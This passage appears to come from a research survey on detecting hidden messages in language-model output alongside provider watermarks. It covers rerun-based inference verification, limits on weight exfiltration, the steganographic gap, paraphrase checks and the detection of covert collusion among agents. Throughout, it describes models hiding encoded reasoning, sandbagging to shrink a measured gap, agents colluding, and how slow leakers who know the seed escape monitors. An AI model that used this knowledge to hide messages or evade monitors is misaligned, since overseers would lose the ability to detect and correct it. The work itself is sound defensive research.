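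Trained detectors also lack a formula for predicting their false alarm rate, which some watermark detectors have. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids the trained detector that comes with SynthID-Text because nobody can formally audit its decisions. It instead uses a statistical formula that predicts how unmarked text will score, so users can set a threshold with a known false alarm rate. Steganalysis has no comparable formula for an unknown hiding method. Researchers can learn a steganalysis detector's false alarm rate only by running it on innocent text like the text it will monitor, which in practice is increasingly watermarked.

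### Text with two watermarks

Experiments on text with two watermarks can partly substitute for experiments on text with a watermark and a hidden message, because in both cases two patterns overlap. Wang and colleagues tested their detector on SymMark, a published scheme that changes both the words' probabilities and how the sampler picks among them. The detector separated SymMark text from unmarked text perfectly in every test, but it made errors on SynthID-Text and on most green lists.

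In that case the second pattern made the text easier to flag, which is mildly reassuring for a monitor that checks only whether a text is unusual. But the comparison was with text that had no pattern at all. Once every innocent reply contains the provider's watermark, a detector has to distinguish text with two patterns from text with one. SymMark's designers also built its two parts to work together and to be found, while the sender of a secret message would want the opposite.

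A more useful test would start with text that carries SynthID-Text, add a second, weak watermark under a different key to half of it, and measure how well a detector without either key can tell the halves apart. The second watermark would stand in for a hidden message. This would require no new hiding method, and researchers could vary the strength of both watermarks.

### Models that learn a watermark

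A model can also learn to produce a watermark that a sampler originally added. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes work from 2024 by Gu and colleagues, who trained student models on the watermarked output of a teacher model. The students reproduced the teacher's watermark with ordinary sampling. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses this effect by marking a dataset with SynthID-Text and then looking for traces of the mark in the output of a model that may have trained on it.

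This makes it harder to distinguish patterns that come from the sampler from those that come from the network. Suppose the key favours "overcast" after "today was cold and". A student that has seen enough marked text may learn to give "overcast" a higher probability. Rerunning the student's network would then show odds of perhaps 70–30 where an otherwise identical model would have 50–50, and the skew would appear to originate in the student. A developer could reasonably attribute it to the training data, but only someone with the teacher's key could check that explanation.

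The teacher model may belong to another company. As more watermarked text reaches the public web, new models may pick up traces of several providers' watermarks, and their developers won't have the keys. It is uncertain how strong these traces would be in a large model trained on mixed data, because the students in these experiments learned from deliberately watermarked text. The excuse claim is somewhat stronger in this case, because without the keys a developer can check an inherited watermark no more easily than any other quirk of training.

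Gu's result also shows that a network can learn a keyed pattern from examples alone, but not that a model could learn one in order to communicate. The researchers trained the students to imitate the teacher and gave them no message to send.

### Whether marking changes a model's behaviour

Some monitors look for changes in behaviour, such as a rise in refusals or false statements, instead of odd word frequencies. If a watermark alone caused such changes, it could trigger these monitors, or people could blame it for a change that had a worse cause.

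Watermarking seems to have little effect on text in ordinary use. In Google's live Gemini trial, user ratings barely differed between marked and unmarked replies. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that its internal tests of Claude's watermark found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models. For prose, the watermark changed the text no more than choosing a new random seed did. For code, it lowered one model's correctness by up to three points and had no measurable effect on the other's.

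Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, found larger effects. They compared marked and unmarked versions of several open models on standard tests of truthfulness and safety, using a green list and a version of Aaronson's keyed sampling. Truthfulness fell in all four models of the main experiment, more with the green list than with keyed sampling. Refusals changed in different directions:

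| Model | Refusals of harmless requests | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Up 14.2% with a green list, 43.5% with keyed sampling | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | Down 7.0% and 9.1% | Up 1.2% and 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Roughly stable | More |

The green-list results are unsurprising, because that method makes second-best words more common. The keyed sampling results are harder to explain, because keyed sampling does not change the average probabilities. Verma and colleagues attribute the keyed sampling results to reduced randomness in how a reply unfolds.

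The first word of the reply may also affect the results. Chat software typically places the same few tokens before every reply, so a watermark that depends only on the preceding tokens would use the same random numbers to choose each reply's first word. If those numbers made a word that opens a refusal more likely, refusals would rise across the whole test. Another key might lower them. Running the same tests with many keys would show whether this happened.

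The two bodies of evidence are compatible. User ratings measure refusals only roughly, but a change as large as the one in Phi-3-Mini would probably have annoyed enough Gemini users to affect the ratings. Google also used a different watermark and a different model. Verma and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and found that the loss of alignment became appreciable above about 0.6, so a provider that uses lower temperatures would see less of it.

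The main lesson for monitoring is that a provider should measure refusals and truthfulness before and after it switches on a watermark or changes its key, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a later shift in behaviour came from the watermark. Verma and colleagues found that generating two to four watermarked replies and having a separate model choose the best largely repaired the damage. Like the watermark, this choice affects which text appears, so a detector of hidden messages would have to allow for it too.

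### Why a small rise in false alarms matters

Suppose a monitor reads a million replies, ten of which contain hidden messages, and its detector finds 90% of them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it flags nine replies with hidden messages and about 10,000 without. An investigator would have to read about 1,100 flagged replies for each message found. At a false alarm rate of 5%, there are about 50,000 false alarms, or more than 5,500 flagged replies to read for each message found.

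If a watermark raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5%, the operator could raise the detector's threshold. How many more messages the detector would then miss depends on how the watermark affects replies that contain messages. Assume that the detector's scores for innocent replies and for replies with messages follow bell curves of equal width but different averages, and that the watermark raises the scores of innocent replies just enough to cause 5% false alarms at the old threshold.

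| Situation | False alarms per million replies | Messages found out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 10,000 | 9 |
| Watermark raises innocent scores only, same threshold | 50,000 | 9 |
| Watermark raises innocent scores only, higher threshold | 10,000 | About 7 |
| Watermark raises all scores equally, higher threshold | 10,000 | 9 |

In the last case, recalibration solves the problem completely. In the third, the watermark hides about two messages in ten from the detector. A study that measured only false alarms on innocent watermarked text would find 5% in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has published the real ones.

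Even without a watermark, the detector in this example performs poorly. Its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 110,000 for half of the flagged replies to contain messages. A detector that wrongly flags several per cent of innocent texts is useful only as a first filter before a check that takes more computation, such as rerunning the model with its key. A watermark that multiplied the alarms by five would then mainly increase the computation needed for the second check.

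### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle the question for text-only detectors by generating replies from one model and one set of prompts, with and without the provider's watermark, and with and without a hidden message.

| | No message | Hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| **No watermark** | Sets the threshold, for example at 1% false alarms | Gives the normal detection rate |
| **Watermark** | Shows whether the watermark causes false alarms | Shows whether the watermark hides messages |

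The researchers first have to keep the detector's threshold fixed. If the false alarm rate on innocent text rises from 1% to 5% when the watermark is on, the raised-baseline claim is correct for that detector. The researchers would then reset the threshold on innocent marked text and measure detection again. If detection were still worse than without the watermark, the watermark would be helping to hide messages. If detection returned to normal, the problem would be the detector's calibration.

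An experiment needs only about 2,300 innocent replies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. Measuring very low rates takes far more, since even 300,000 innocent replies without a single false alarm would only show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000.

A future experiment should compare the same model with the watermark on and off, because the audit of Claude shows that sibling models also differ in ways unrelated to the watermark. Researchers should repeat the comparison with many keys, since the result for one key may be unrepresentative, and report refusals separately. They should test a green list as well as SynthID-Text with few and many rounds. This would also test the mathematical prediction that the green list has a clear effect and SynthID-Text has little or none when a detector without marked training samples judges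 one reply at a time. Detectors that pool replies need a separate trial.

The replies with messages need two versions. In one, the model's probabilities would carry the message and leave the watermark intact. In the other, the sampler would encode the message in word choices that the watermark also uses, which could displace part of the watermark. Because of this difference, the researchers should report the two separately. The messages could be random bits, so the experiment would not require a misaligned model.

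Researchers could run this experiment now with an open model and the public SynthID-Text code. To run it on Claude, they would need Anthropic's help to get replies without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues ask providers to release matched outputs with and without the watermark so that outsiders can check claims about quality. Those outputs would also supply the replies without secret messages that this experiment needs.

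## Experiments that rerun the model with its sampling key

A monitor that can rerun the model can compute which tokens the model and the sampler should have produced, so it doesn't have to learn from samples what innocent text looks like. Researchers have tested this approach, called inference verification, on open models since late 2025, using text without watermarks. But a watermark key does much the same job as the random seed that these checks already use, so a monitor with the key should be able to account for the watermark and look for deviations it doesn't explain.

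### How a rerun checks a reply

In the system that Rinberg and colleagues propose, a check has four steps:

1. The server that handles users' requests records each prompt and reply, along with the random seed, the sampling settings and the exact versions of the model and the code.
2. A separate, trusted machine picks some of these records at random, in a way that the serving software cannot predict.
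3. This machine runs the prompt and the recorded reply through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the probabilities at every position in one pass.
4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed, works out which token the sampler should have picked at each position, and scores how far the recorded token is from that one.

The machine reads the recorded reply instead of writing a new one because a single different word would change everything after it. Reading is also faster, since models typically process existing text three to ten times as fast as they generate it.

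Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed the scoring method, whose name is short for "divergence from reference". It suits samplers that use the Gumbel-max trick. The score is the gap

δ = (zₑ + T·gₑ) − (zᵣ + T·gᵣ),

where e is the token the verifier expects, r is the token in the reply, z is a raw score, g is the noise that the seed produces, and T is the temperature. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" both have a raw score of 5, T is 1, and the seed gives them noise of 0.9 and 0.3. The totals are 5.9 and 5.3, so the sampler should write "overcast". If it did, δ is 0. If the reply has "grey", δ is 0.6.

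### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round their results at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and still gave 80 different replies. Special software can remove these differences on fixed hardware, but large providers often run a mix of chips and programs.

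Rounding matters mainly when two tokens nearly tie. If the totals for "overcast" and "grey" were 5.901 and 5.900, a tiny rounding error could reverse the choice, but it could hardly close a gap of 0.6. In honest reruns of Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9% of the tokens that passed the sampler's filters had a gap of about 0.15 or less.

Karvonen and colleagues also counted how often the recorded token was exactly the expected one, including when they deliberately gave the verifier the wrong seed:

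| Model | Tokens that match with the right seed | Tokens that match with the wrong seed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95% to nearly 100%, depending on hardware and software | 85% |

The high match rates with the wrong seed show that the random numbers usually don't affect which token these models produce. Only about 15% to 24% of tokens changed with the random numbers, and a watermark or a message from the sampler has to fit into tokens like these.

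### What DiFR detected

The DiFR experiments tested whether the score reveals faults in how a provider runs a model. Two of the faults were a wrong seed and 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The experiments measured success by AUC, the chance that a faulty batch of text scores higher than a correct one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC reached 0.9993 for 4-bit quantisation with 300 tokens and 0.9999 for a wrong seed with 100. If only thresholds with under 1% false alarms count, the figure for quantisation is 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1 with 1,000.

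Smaller faults were harder to detect. The AUC for detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens when the honest text came from a mix of hardware. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

The test most like a hidden message used a simulated bug. For 1% of tokens, the sampler ignored the model's probabilities and picked at random between the top two candidates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not separate this bug from benign variation. A version that counted only the largest gaps reached a perfect AUC with 10,000 tokens, about 100 of which were affected by the bug. How a monitor combines the scores can therefore matter as much as the scores themselves. A deliberate sender would presumably be harder to catch than a random bug.

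Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed records of the network's internal activity, and the comparison revealed 4-bit quantisation within two tokens. These records only verify the network, so a watermark added by the sampler would not disturb them, and they would not expose a message that the sampler added.

### How much room is left for hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues used the same kind of score to limit how much data a compromised server could smuggle out. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 500 prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens. They counted how many tokens the verifier would accept at each position. A position with only one acceptable token can carry no information, and a position with two can carry at most one bit. The sum of these limits across positions is an upper limit for any sender who wants to pass the check.

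On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, less than 0.5% of the capacity was left, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. An attacker would need more than 200 days to copy a one-terabyte model, instead of about one day. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the results only slightly.

The limit is less reassuring for short messages. A token chosen freely from the whole vocabulary could carry about 16 bits, and 0.5% of that is 0.08 bits. Over a 500-token reply this adds up to 40 bits, which is far too little to copy a model but enough to send an eight-letter word. The 200-fold figure compares the verified server with one that can send any tokens, including gibberish. Natural-looking text has far less room for a hidden message. The DiFR measurements imply about 0.39 bits of free choice per token for the same model, so by this rough calculation verification reduces the room for a well-disguised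 message about fivefold.

The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 10⁻² (1%) for the main result, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent (0.01%). The lower figure is probably the intended one, because the paper's graphs show false alarms in per cent. Both rates are per token. If errors were independent, a harmless 500-token reply would contain at least one false alarm about 5% of the time at the lower rate and 99% of the time at the higher one.

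Even the lower rate is too high for a monitor that raises an alarm at the first bad token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested that policy on sequences of 250 replies, and it flagged 98% to 100% of the harmless sequences. Each sequence had roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, so at a rate of 0.01% it should contain five to eleven false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues had let each provider decide how to combine scores and had not recommended this policy.

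Counting replies with any mismatch would not work either, because 41% to 87% of harmless replies had at least one, depending on the model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate evidence across replies and treat mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain separately. Suppose 10% of harmless replies contain a mismatch of a certain size. A reply with one might multiply the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one by 0.5. In harmless traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average unless such mismatches become more frequent.

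The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200 times its starting value. The probability that harmless traffic ever reaches that level is at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for calibration errors brings the total probability of a false alarm to at most 1%. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay similar to those used for calibration, so a provider should recalibrate after turning on a watermark or changing its settings.

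In the experiments, the new test raised no false alarms and caught every sequence from a sender who did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 replies. Senders who knew the seed and sent data slowly often escaped detection for all 250 replies, especially on the two models that route each token through only some of their parts. The paper concludes that leaking data this slowly would make it harder to steal a whole model but could still reveal small secrets.

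### Messages from the model itself

All of these results concern tampered serving software. They do not extend to a model that puts a message into its own word probabilities, because the trusted copy computes the same probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The check would probably help if someone changed the network after the provider had made its trusted copy. DiFR detected quantisation, a small change to the weights, within a few hundred tokens. But a tendency to hide messages that arose in training is already in the trusted copy, so a successful rerun only shows that the suspicious words came from the model and not from the software around it.

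### Adding the watermark key

Rinberg and colleagues say that their method is fully compatible with watermarks, as long as the verification server also has any private key the watermark uses. Neither they nor Karvonen and colleagues tested this.

*MirrorMark* (2026) notes that Aaronson's keyed sampling is deterministic, so the key takes the place of the seed. A verifier that didn't account for the watermark would compare the reply with unrelated random numbers. The wrong-seed experiment suggests that, on a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could mistake harmless marked text for tampering within about 100 tokens. Giving the verifier the key should return the match rate to normal.

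Rerunning a model that uses SynthID-Text requires more than the key. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) notes that the key fixes every token's scores but leaves part of each choice to chance. If the software calculates the tournament's final probabilities directly, as in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), it makes one ordinary random draw per token. The provider then needs to log only the seed for those draws.

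In one round, for example, the key might raise the probability of "overcast" from 50% to 75%. The sampler then draws a number u between 0 and 1 and writes "overcast" if u is below 0.75. If the logged seed gives u = 0.62, the correct word is "overcast".

| What the monitor has, besides the model and prompt | Word it expects | If the reply has "overcast" | If the reply has "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
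| Key only | Either, at 75–25 | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Seed only | "Grey", because 0.62 is above 0.5 | Raises a false alarm | Misses the tampering |
| Key and seed | "Overcast" | Accepts it | Flags it |

With the seed but not the key, the monitor would be wrong about a quarter of the even choices in which the two words' scores differ. With 30 rounds, it would be wrong about more than 40% of all even choices. With the key but not the seed, it can check only whether the words are plausible, so a compromised sampler can still use the remaining entropy calculated earlier.

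The verifier also needs the software's list of used four-token windows, because the software leaves a choice unmarked when its window has recurred. If the list starts empty with each reply, as in the published code, the verifier can rebuild it from the reply. If the list spans many replies, the verifier needs those replies in their original order. If the software also lists windows from the prompt, as in Desyatirikov's modified version, the verifier must list them too. With the wrong list, the verifier would check for a marked choice where the software had correctly made an ordinary one.

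The watermark should not make rounding errors more disruptive, at least for choices between two words. Suppose rounding moves the probability of "overcast" from 50% to 50.1%. Without a watermark, this changes the chosen word once in a thousand draws. The tournament magnifies the difference under some keys and shrinks it under others, but the average probability over keys stays the same, so the word still changes once in a thousand draws on average. An experiment would have to test whether this holds for real vocabularies.

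Someone other than the possible sender must set the seeds, because whoever controls the random numbers can use them to encode a message that a rerun will reproduce. A fixed watermark key is safer in this respect, since the serving software cannot choose a different one without failing the check. But that software usually has to know the key, and in the follow-up experiments, senders who knew the random numbers in advance were harder to catch. A provider could keep the key in a separate trusted component that supplies the numbers one token at a time. Rinberg and colleagues suggest such an arrangement for seeds and expect the cryptography to take little computation compared with running the model.

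### Testing the excuse

With both the key and the logged seed, a monitor can test a developer's claim that the watermark caused a suspicious pattern. Suppose a detector raises an alarm because "overcast" appears in 18 of 20 places where "grey" would have fitted equally well. The rerun could have three results:

- The network gave "overcast" about 50% each time, and the words match the key and seed. The watermark and ordinary chance explain the pattern.
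- The network gave it about 50%, but many of the words do not match. The watermark did not choose them, and the serving software needs investigation.
- The network gave it about 90%, and the words match. The sampler worked correctly, but the preference came from the network, so the excuse fails.

The third result does not prove that the model was sending a message, but it removes the watermark from the list of explanations.

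When an alarm concerns a whole reply rather than particular words, the monitor could generate a few hundred replies to the same prompt with the watermark off and run the same detector on them. If the detector flags these replies as often as watermarked ones, the watermark is not causing the alarms. This comparison requires the model but not the key.

### What the check costs

Spot checks need only modest computing. If 1% of replies contained smuggled data, a random sample of about 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Random sampling therefore suits detecting the theft of a large model, which takes many replies. If only one reply in a million contained a message, the same chance would require about 4.6 million reruns. For rare messages, it makes more sense to rerun the replies that a less compute-intensive detector has already flagged.

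Rerunning the model takes more engineering work in commercial systems, many of which use speculative decoding, where a small model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or replaces them. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding. For at least one common version, the provider would have to record how the software arrived at each token.

Storing prompts reduces users' privacy, because prompts may contain medical, legal or business information. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and examining a person's traffic more closely only when the count passes a threshold. Staff would then see less of the data, but the company would still have to keep all of it.

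*Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) describes how SynthID's method uses the same key to write and detect the watermark, so wider access to the key makes forgery easier. Forged marks would mainly make the public detectors less reliable. A rerun would still reveal the forgery, because it starts from the provider's own records, which would not include the forged text.

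The provider can avoid most of this risk by keeping the key on the isolated verification server and giving monitors only the scores. Giving the key to an internal team or an auditor who already has access to the weights adds comparatively little risk, because the weights are far more valuable than the key.

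## Experiments that measure what a hidden message does

In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues described models' ability to hide messages as "nascent". By that autumn, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) had found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that models readily learn to pass on a hidden message but mostly fail to learn to reason in hidden form, except on one unusually convenient task. The ability to hide messages also differs widely between models. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that the usual score, how often a recipient recovers the message, is a poor measure of this ability.

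Rerunning the model with the sampling key cannot expose a message that the model sends through its own word probabilities. To look for such messages, Anwar and colleagues measure how a text affects its reader. A hidden message is only worth sending if it changes what the recipient does, and that change may be visible even when the message is not. Their method compares two readers of the same text, so it needs no baseline of text known to contain no hidden messages.

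### The steganographic gap

One reader, the receiver, is a model that may know the code. The other, the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. The tester chooses a task with known answers and scores each reader on it with and without the suspect text. A reader's gain from the text is

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text),

where U is the best average score that the reader can reach. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains:

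Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Dividing Δ by the receiver's gain produces a normalised gap, which is at most 1.

For example, suppose a task has two possible answers and both readers get 50% right without the text. With the text, the receiver gets 90% right and the sentinel 60%. Their gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing that by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel missed three-quarters of the benefit the receiver got from the text. If the sentinel had also reached 90%, the gap would be zero, even if the text looked odd.

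When the suspect text is a model's own reasoning, that model is both sender and receiver. Anwar and colleagues give the reasoning to both readers and tell them to answer immediately, so they have little chance to work out the answer on their own.

One test used a puzzle in which the model tracks a coin through a series of flips and predicts which side ends up on top. The researchers trained one model to solve it without any code, one to use two code words in its reasoning, and one to use four.

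| Receiver | Sentinel | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code | 52 points | About 4 points | 0.92 |
| Two code words | No code | 50 points | About 15 points | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 52 points | 37 points | 0.29 |
| No code | No code | 35 points | 34 points | 0.01 |

The gap was also about zero when both readers were the same code-using model. When a sentinel lacked two of the code words, the gap could be either 0.29 or 0.70. The number of unknown words therefore does not predict the gap, so testers have to measure it.

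The choice of sentinel also affects the result. When Anwar and colleagues scrambled a growing share of the words the sentinel saw, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. A much smaller sentinel produced negative gaps at low levels of scrambling, because it had more to gain from the text. In the coin puzzle, giving a sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap, because the sentinel worked out the code more often. A positive gap can therefore mean only that the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels, since a gap that persists with capable ones is better evidence of a hidden message.

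### A signal that anyone can read

Some signals, such as tone, need no secret code. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then predict the decision from its summary alone. In the training data the decision depended on the applicant's nationality. The researchers rewarded a negative tone for one nationality and a positive tone for the other, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality.

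The gap was not positive in either task. When the task was to name the applicant's nationality, neither reader gained anything from the summary, so the gap was zero. When the task was to predict the decision, both readers reached about 88% accuracy, but the sentinel had started from a lower score and so gained about twice as much as the receiver, which makes the normalised gap −1. The summaries did carry a biased signal, but any capable model could read it. A monitor that measures the gap would therefore miss this kind of bias and need a separate test for it.

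### Why a watermark should not create a gap

A provider chooses its watermark key without reference to the task, and neither reader normally has the key. Neither should therefore learn anything about the right answer from the watermark, so it should not add to the gap. Anwar and colleagues note that the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, not on how much of it there is, so a single decisive bit can produce a much larger gap than a great deal of irrelevant content.

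The argument is stronger for a distortion-free watermark, which leaves each reader's average score over all keys unchanged. In the example above, the gains would stay at 40 and 10 points. A green list changes the text and might make the reasoning slightly less useful to every reader. If both gains fell by 5 points, the gap would still be 30 points, but the normalised gap would rise from 0.75 to 0.86. A tester who compares marked and unmarked text should therefore report both the gap and the normalised gap.

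A fixed key could still make the measurement noisier. Anwar and colleagues sample several pieces of reasoning for each problem to reduce random error, but under a fixed key these samples would resemble one another and add less information. Testing more problems, with fewer samples per problem, would largely avoid this.

If this reasoning is right, the raised-baseline claim hardly applies to a monitor that measures the gap, and the excuse claim is also weaker. A developer could not plausibly attribute a large gap to an ordinary watermark, because the watermark gives the receiver no advantage over the sentinel. The monitor could reject that excuse without the key, though it would still have to rule out a difference in ability between the two readers.

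The exception is a watermark whose payload is relevant to the task and readable by the receiver. The gap would then correctly be positive, because the watermark would be carrying a secret message.

All of this is inferred from the definition. No published experiment appears to have measured the gap on watermarked text. The existing tests also use codes that researchers designed or rewarded, so it is uncertain how well the method would detect a code that a model developed unprompted.

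### When the gap can be measured

Anwar and colleagues set three conditions for using the method:

- The monitor can intercept the text and replay it to both readers.
- It can observe the readers' decisions in a controlled setting, without letting them take irreversible actions.
- The message affects those decisions within the period of the test.

A model's written reasoning usually meets all three conditions, but a chat reply meant for an accomplice outside the company does not, because the monitor cannot test the accomplice, whether that is a person or another company's model. The method would also miss a message that the recipient acts on only months later.

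The tester also has to choose a task that the message helps with. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some mathematical reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve the problem, but large when the task was to spot remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. They suggest running a set of tasks, each based on a specific threat.

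If the tester's prompts fail to bring out the sentinel's full ability, the gap looks too large and may cause a false alarm, and if they fail to bring out the receiver's, it looks too small. A misaligned receiver might also shrink the gap by doing badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is difficult to do convincingly, because the receiver would have to match the performance of a sentinel whose identity the tester can keep secret.

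### Anthropic's check with paraphrased reasoning

According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had publicly reported tests to rule out encoded reasoning. The check that Anthropic (2026) applied to Claude Opus 4.6 asks whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has taught it a useful code:

1. Researchers collect reasoning that led the trained model to correct answers.
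2. A separate model paraphrases this reasoning, with the aim of keeping the content and removing any code.
3. The researchers take two copies of the model from before reinforcement learning, and train one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases.
4. They compare the two copies on new problems.

If a code in the original wording helped the model, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse. In Anthropic's earlier experiments with maths problems, encoded reasoning did not seem to play a significant role.

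A watermark should not affect this comparison much, because the check also measures how useful the text is. The copy trained on the original reasoning might learn to reproduce the watermark, as models have in other experiments, but that would not help it solve more problems.

Anwar and colleagues object that either result is ambiguous. Equal scores could mean that there was no code, that the paraphrases preserved one, or that the first copy failed to learn it from the examples. A lower score after paraphrasing could mean that the paraphrases removed a code, dropped a legitimate step in the reasoning, or were harder to learn from.

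To test paraphrasing, Anwar and colleagues planted six known codes in loan summaries, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning. Before paraphrasing, a model trained on each code read it with 100% accuracy, while a reader without the code could expect about 70%. After paraphrasing with a gentle prompt adapted from Anthropic's, accuracy stayed at 84% or higher for five of the six codes. A more aggressive prompt disrupted all four formatting and wording codes, but it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the gentle prompt. One paraphrase changed a year's expenses into a month's.

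Codes carried by the text's meaning largely survived both prompts, because a paraphrase that preserves the meaning necessarily preserves any signal in it.

On the same summaries, the steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 points. Part of the largest gap was spurious, because the unfamiliar style of the summaries lowered the sentinel's accuracy. When Anwar and colleagues had the sentinel rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%.

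The comparison is somewhat biased towards finding a gap, because the researchers knew what the codes were about and could choose a suitable task. They acknowledge that codes a model develops during training may be less distinct and easier for a paraphraser to remove. Their results show that the paraphrasing step can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Paraphrase first, then mark

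A company could also paraphrase a model's output to destroy any code in the wording before the text reaches its recipient. This would damage a watermark too. SynthID-Text computes each token's scores from the four tokens before it, so a token still provides evidence of the watermark only if the paraphrase leaves it and the four tokens before it unchanged.

The paraphrasing tests by Anwar and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the loss, although the summaries had no watermark. In the gentle paraphrases, 27% to 54% of the word pairs were new, compared with 68% to 84% in the aggressive ones. A run of five words contains four neighbouring pairs, so if the changes fell at random and each word were one token, 4% to 29% of the runs in a gentle paraphrase would come from the original text, and about 1% or fewer in an aggressive one. The real figures would probably be higher, because changes tend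 to cluster.

These percentages understate the effect on detection. The watermark's signal grows in proportion to the length of the text, while random variation grows with its square root. If only a tenth of the tokens still provide evidence, the detector needs about 100 times as much text to reach the same confidence.

A provider that paraphrases text before publishing it therefore has to watermark the paraphrase. The simplest way is to have the paraphrasing model write with the watermark switched on. The European Commission's guidelines don't require a mark on reasoning that nobody outside the company sees, so the provider could paraphrase that reasoning without one.

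This order also helps monitoring because the paraphrasing model and its sampler choose the final words, so the suspect model mainly influences what the text says. A monitor with the key could rerun the paraphrasing model on the original draft and check every word. But the monitor would have to treat the paraphrasing server as another place where someone could insert a message. The provider would also face the trade-off in the loan experiment between removing codes and preserving content.

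Paraphrasing can also expose a message instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to narrow the gap by paraphrasing the coded coin-flip reasoning, and penalized it whenever the receiver's answer changed. The model nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the reasoning understandable to the sentinel.

### Detecting coordination from agents' behaviour

When agents from several companies work on a shared platform, a monitor may be unable to access the models or test them as receivers. In a procurement auction, for example, some suppliers' agents might secretly agree who will win each round. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) presents a detector for such cases that uses only the agents' messages, their tool calls and the timing of both.

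The detector combines five kinds of evidence. The main one is whether an agent's output is statistically related to the outcome, such as who wins, over many repeated runs. The detector also tests whether that relationship disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled, and looks for unusual word frequencies, timing and sequences of tool calls. The operator uses episodes known to be innocent to set an alarm threshold that allows false alarms in 1% or 0.1% of cases.

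Ghanem proves a limit on any detector of this kind. If α is the false alarm rate and ε is the divergence between innocent and coordinated behaviour, the share of coordinated episodes that the detector finds is at most

α + √(ε/2).

Here ε is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With a divergence of 0.005 nats and a false alarm rate of 1%, no detector can find more than 6% of the coordinated episodes. Agents that communicate less per round can usually stay closer to innocent behaviour. Ghanem concludes that below a certain rate of hidden communication, detection is no better than chance, so a detector flags coordinated episodes no more often than innocent ones.

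The theorem does not specify that rate. The performance figures in Ghanem's tables are illustrative placeholders, so they are not evidence that the detector works. The rate also depends on the sender's skill. Older results on perfect steganography show that an ideal scheme can use nearly all the free choices in a text to hide a message without causing any divergence.

A monitor can accumulate evidence against less skilled senders. If it links 100 independent episodes, each with a divergence of 0.005 nats, the total is 0.5 nats and the ceiling on detection rises from 6% to 51%. The ceiling falls again if the monitor sees only some of the messages, so Ghanem suggests linking each agent's records across sessions.

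The limit applies to monitors that only observe. A tester who can replay a message to its receiver, as measuring the steganographic gap requires, has more evidence and might detect a hidden message that leaves no statistical trace in the text.

A watermark would affect the detector's evidence from wording more than its evidence from outcomes. Agents that run the same model with the same key would favour the same words, so a detector that compared their wording could wrongly flag them as coordinating. But the key is unrelated to who wins the auction, so the watermark should not create a relationship between messages and outcomes. Calibrating the detector on watermarked episodes without coordination would correct much of the remaining problem.

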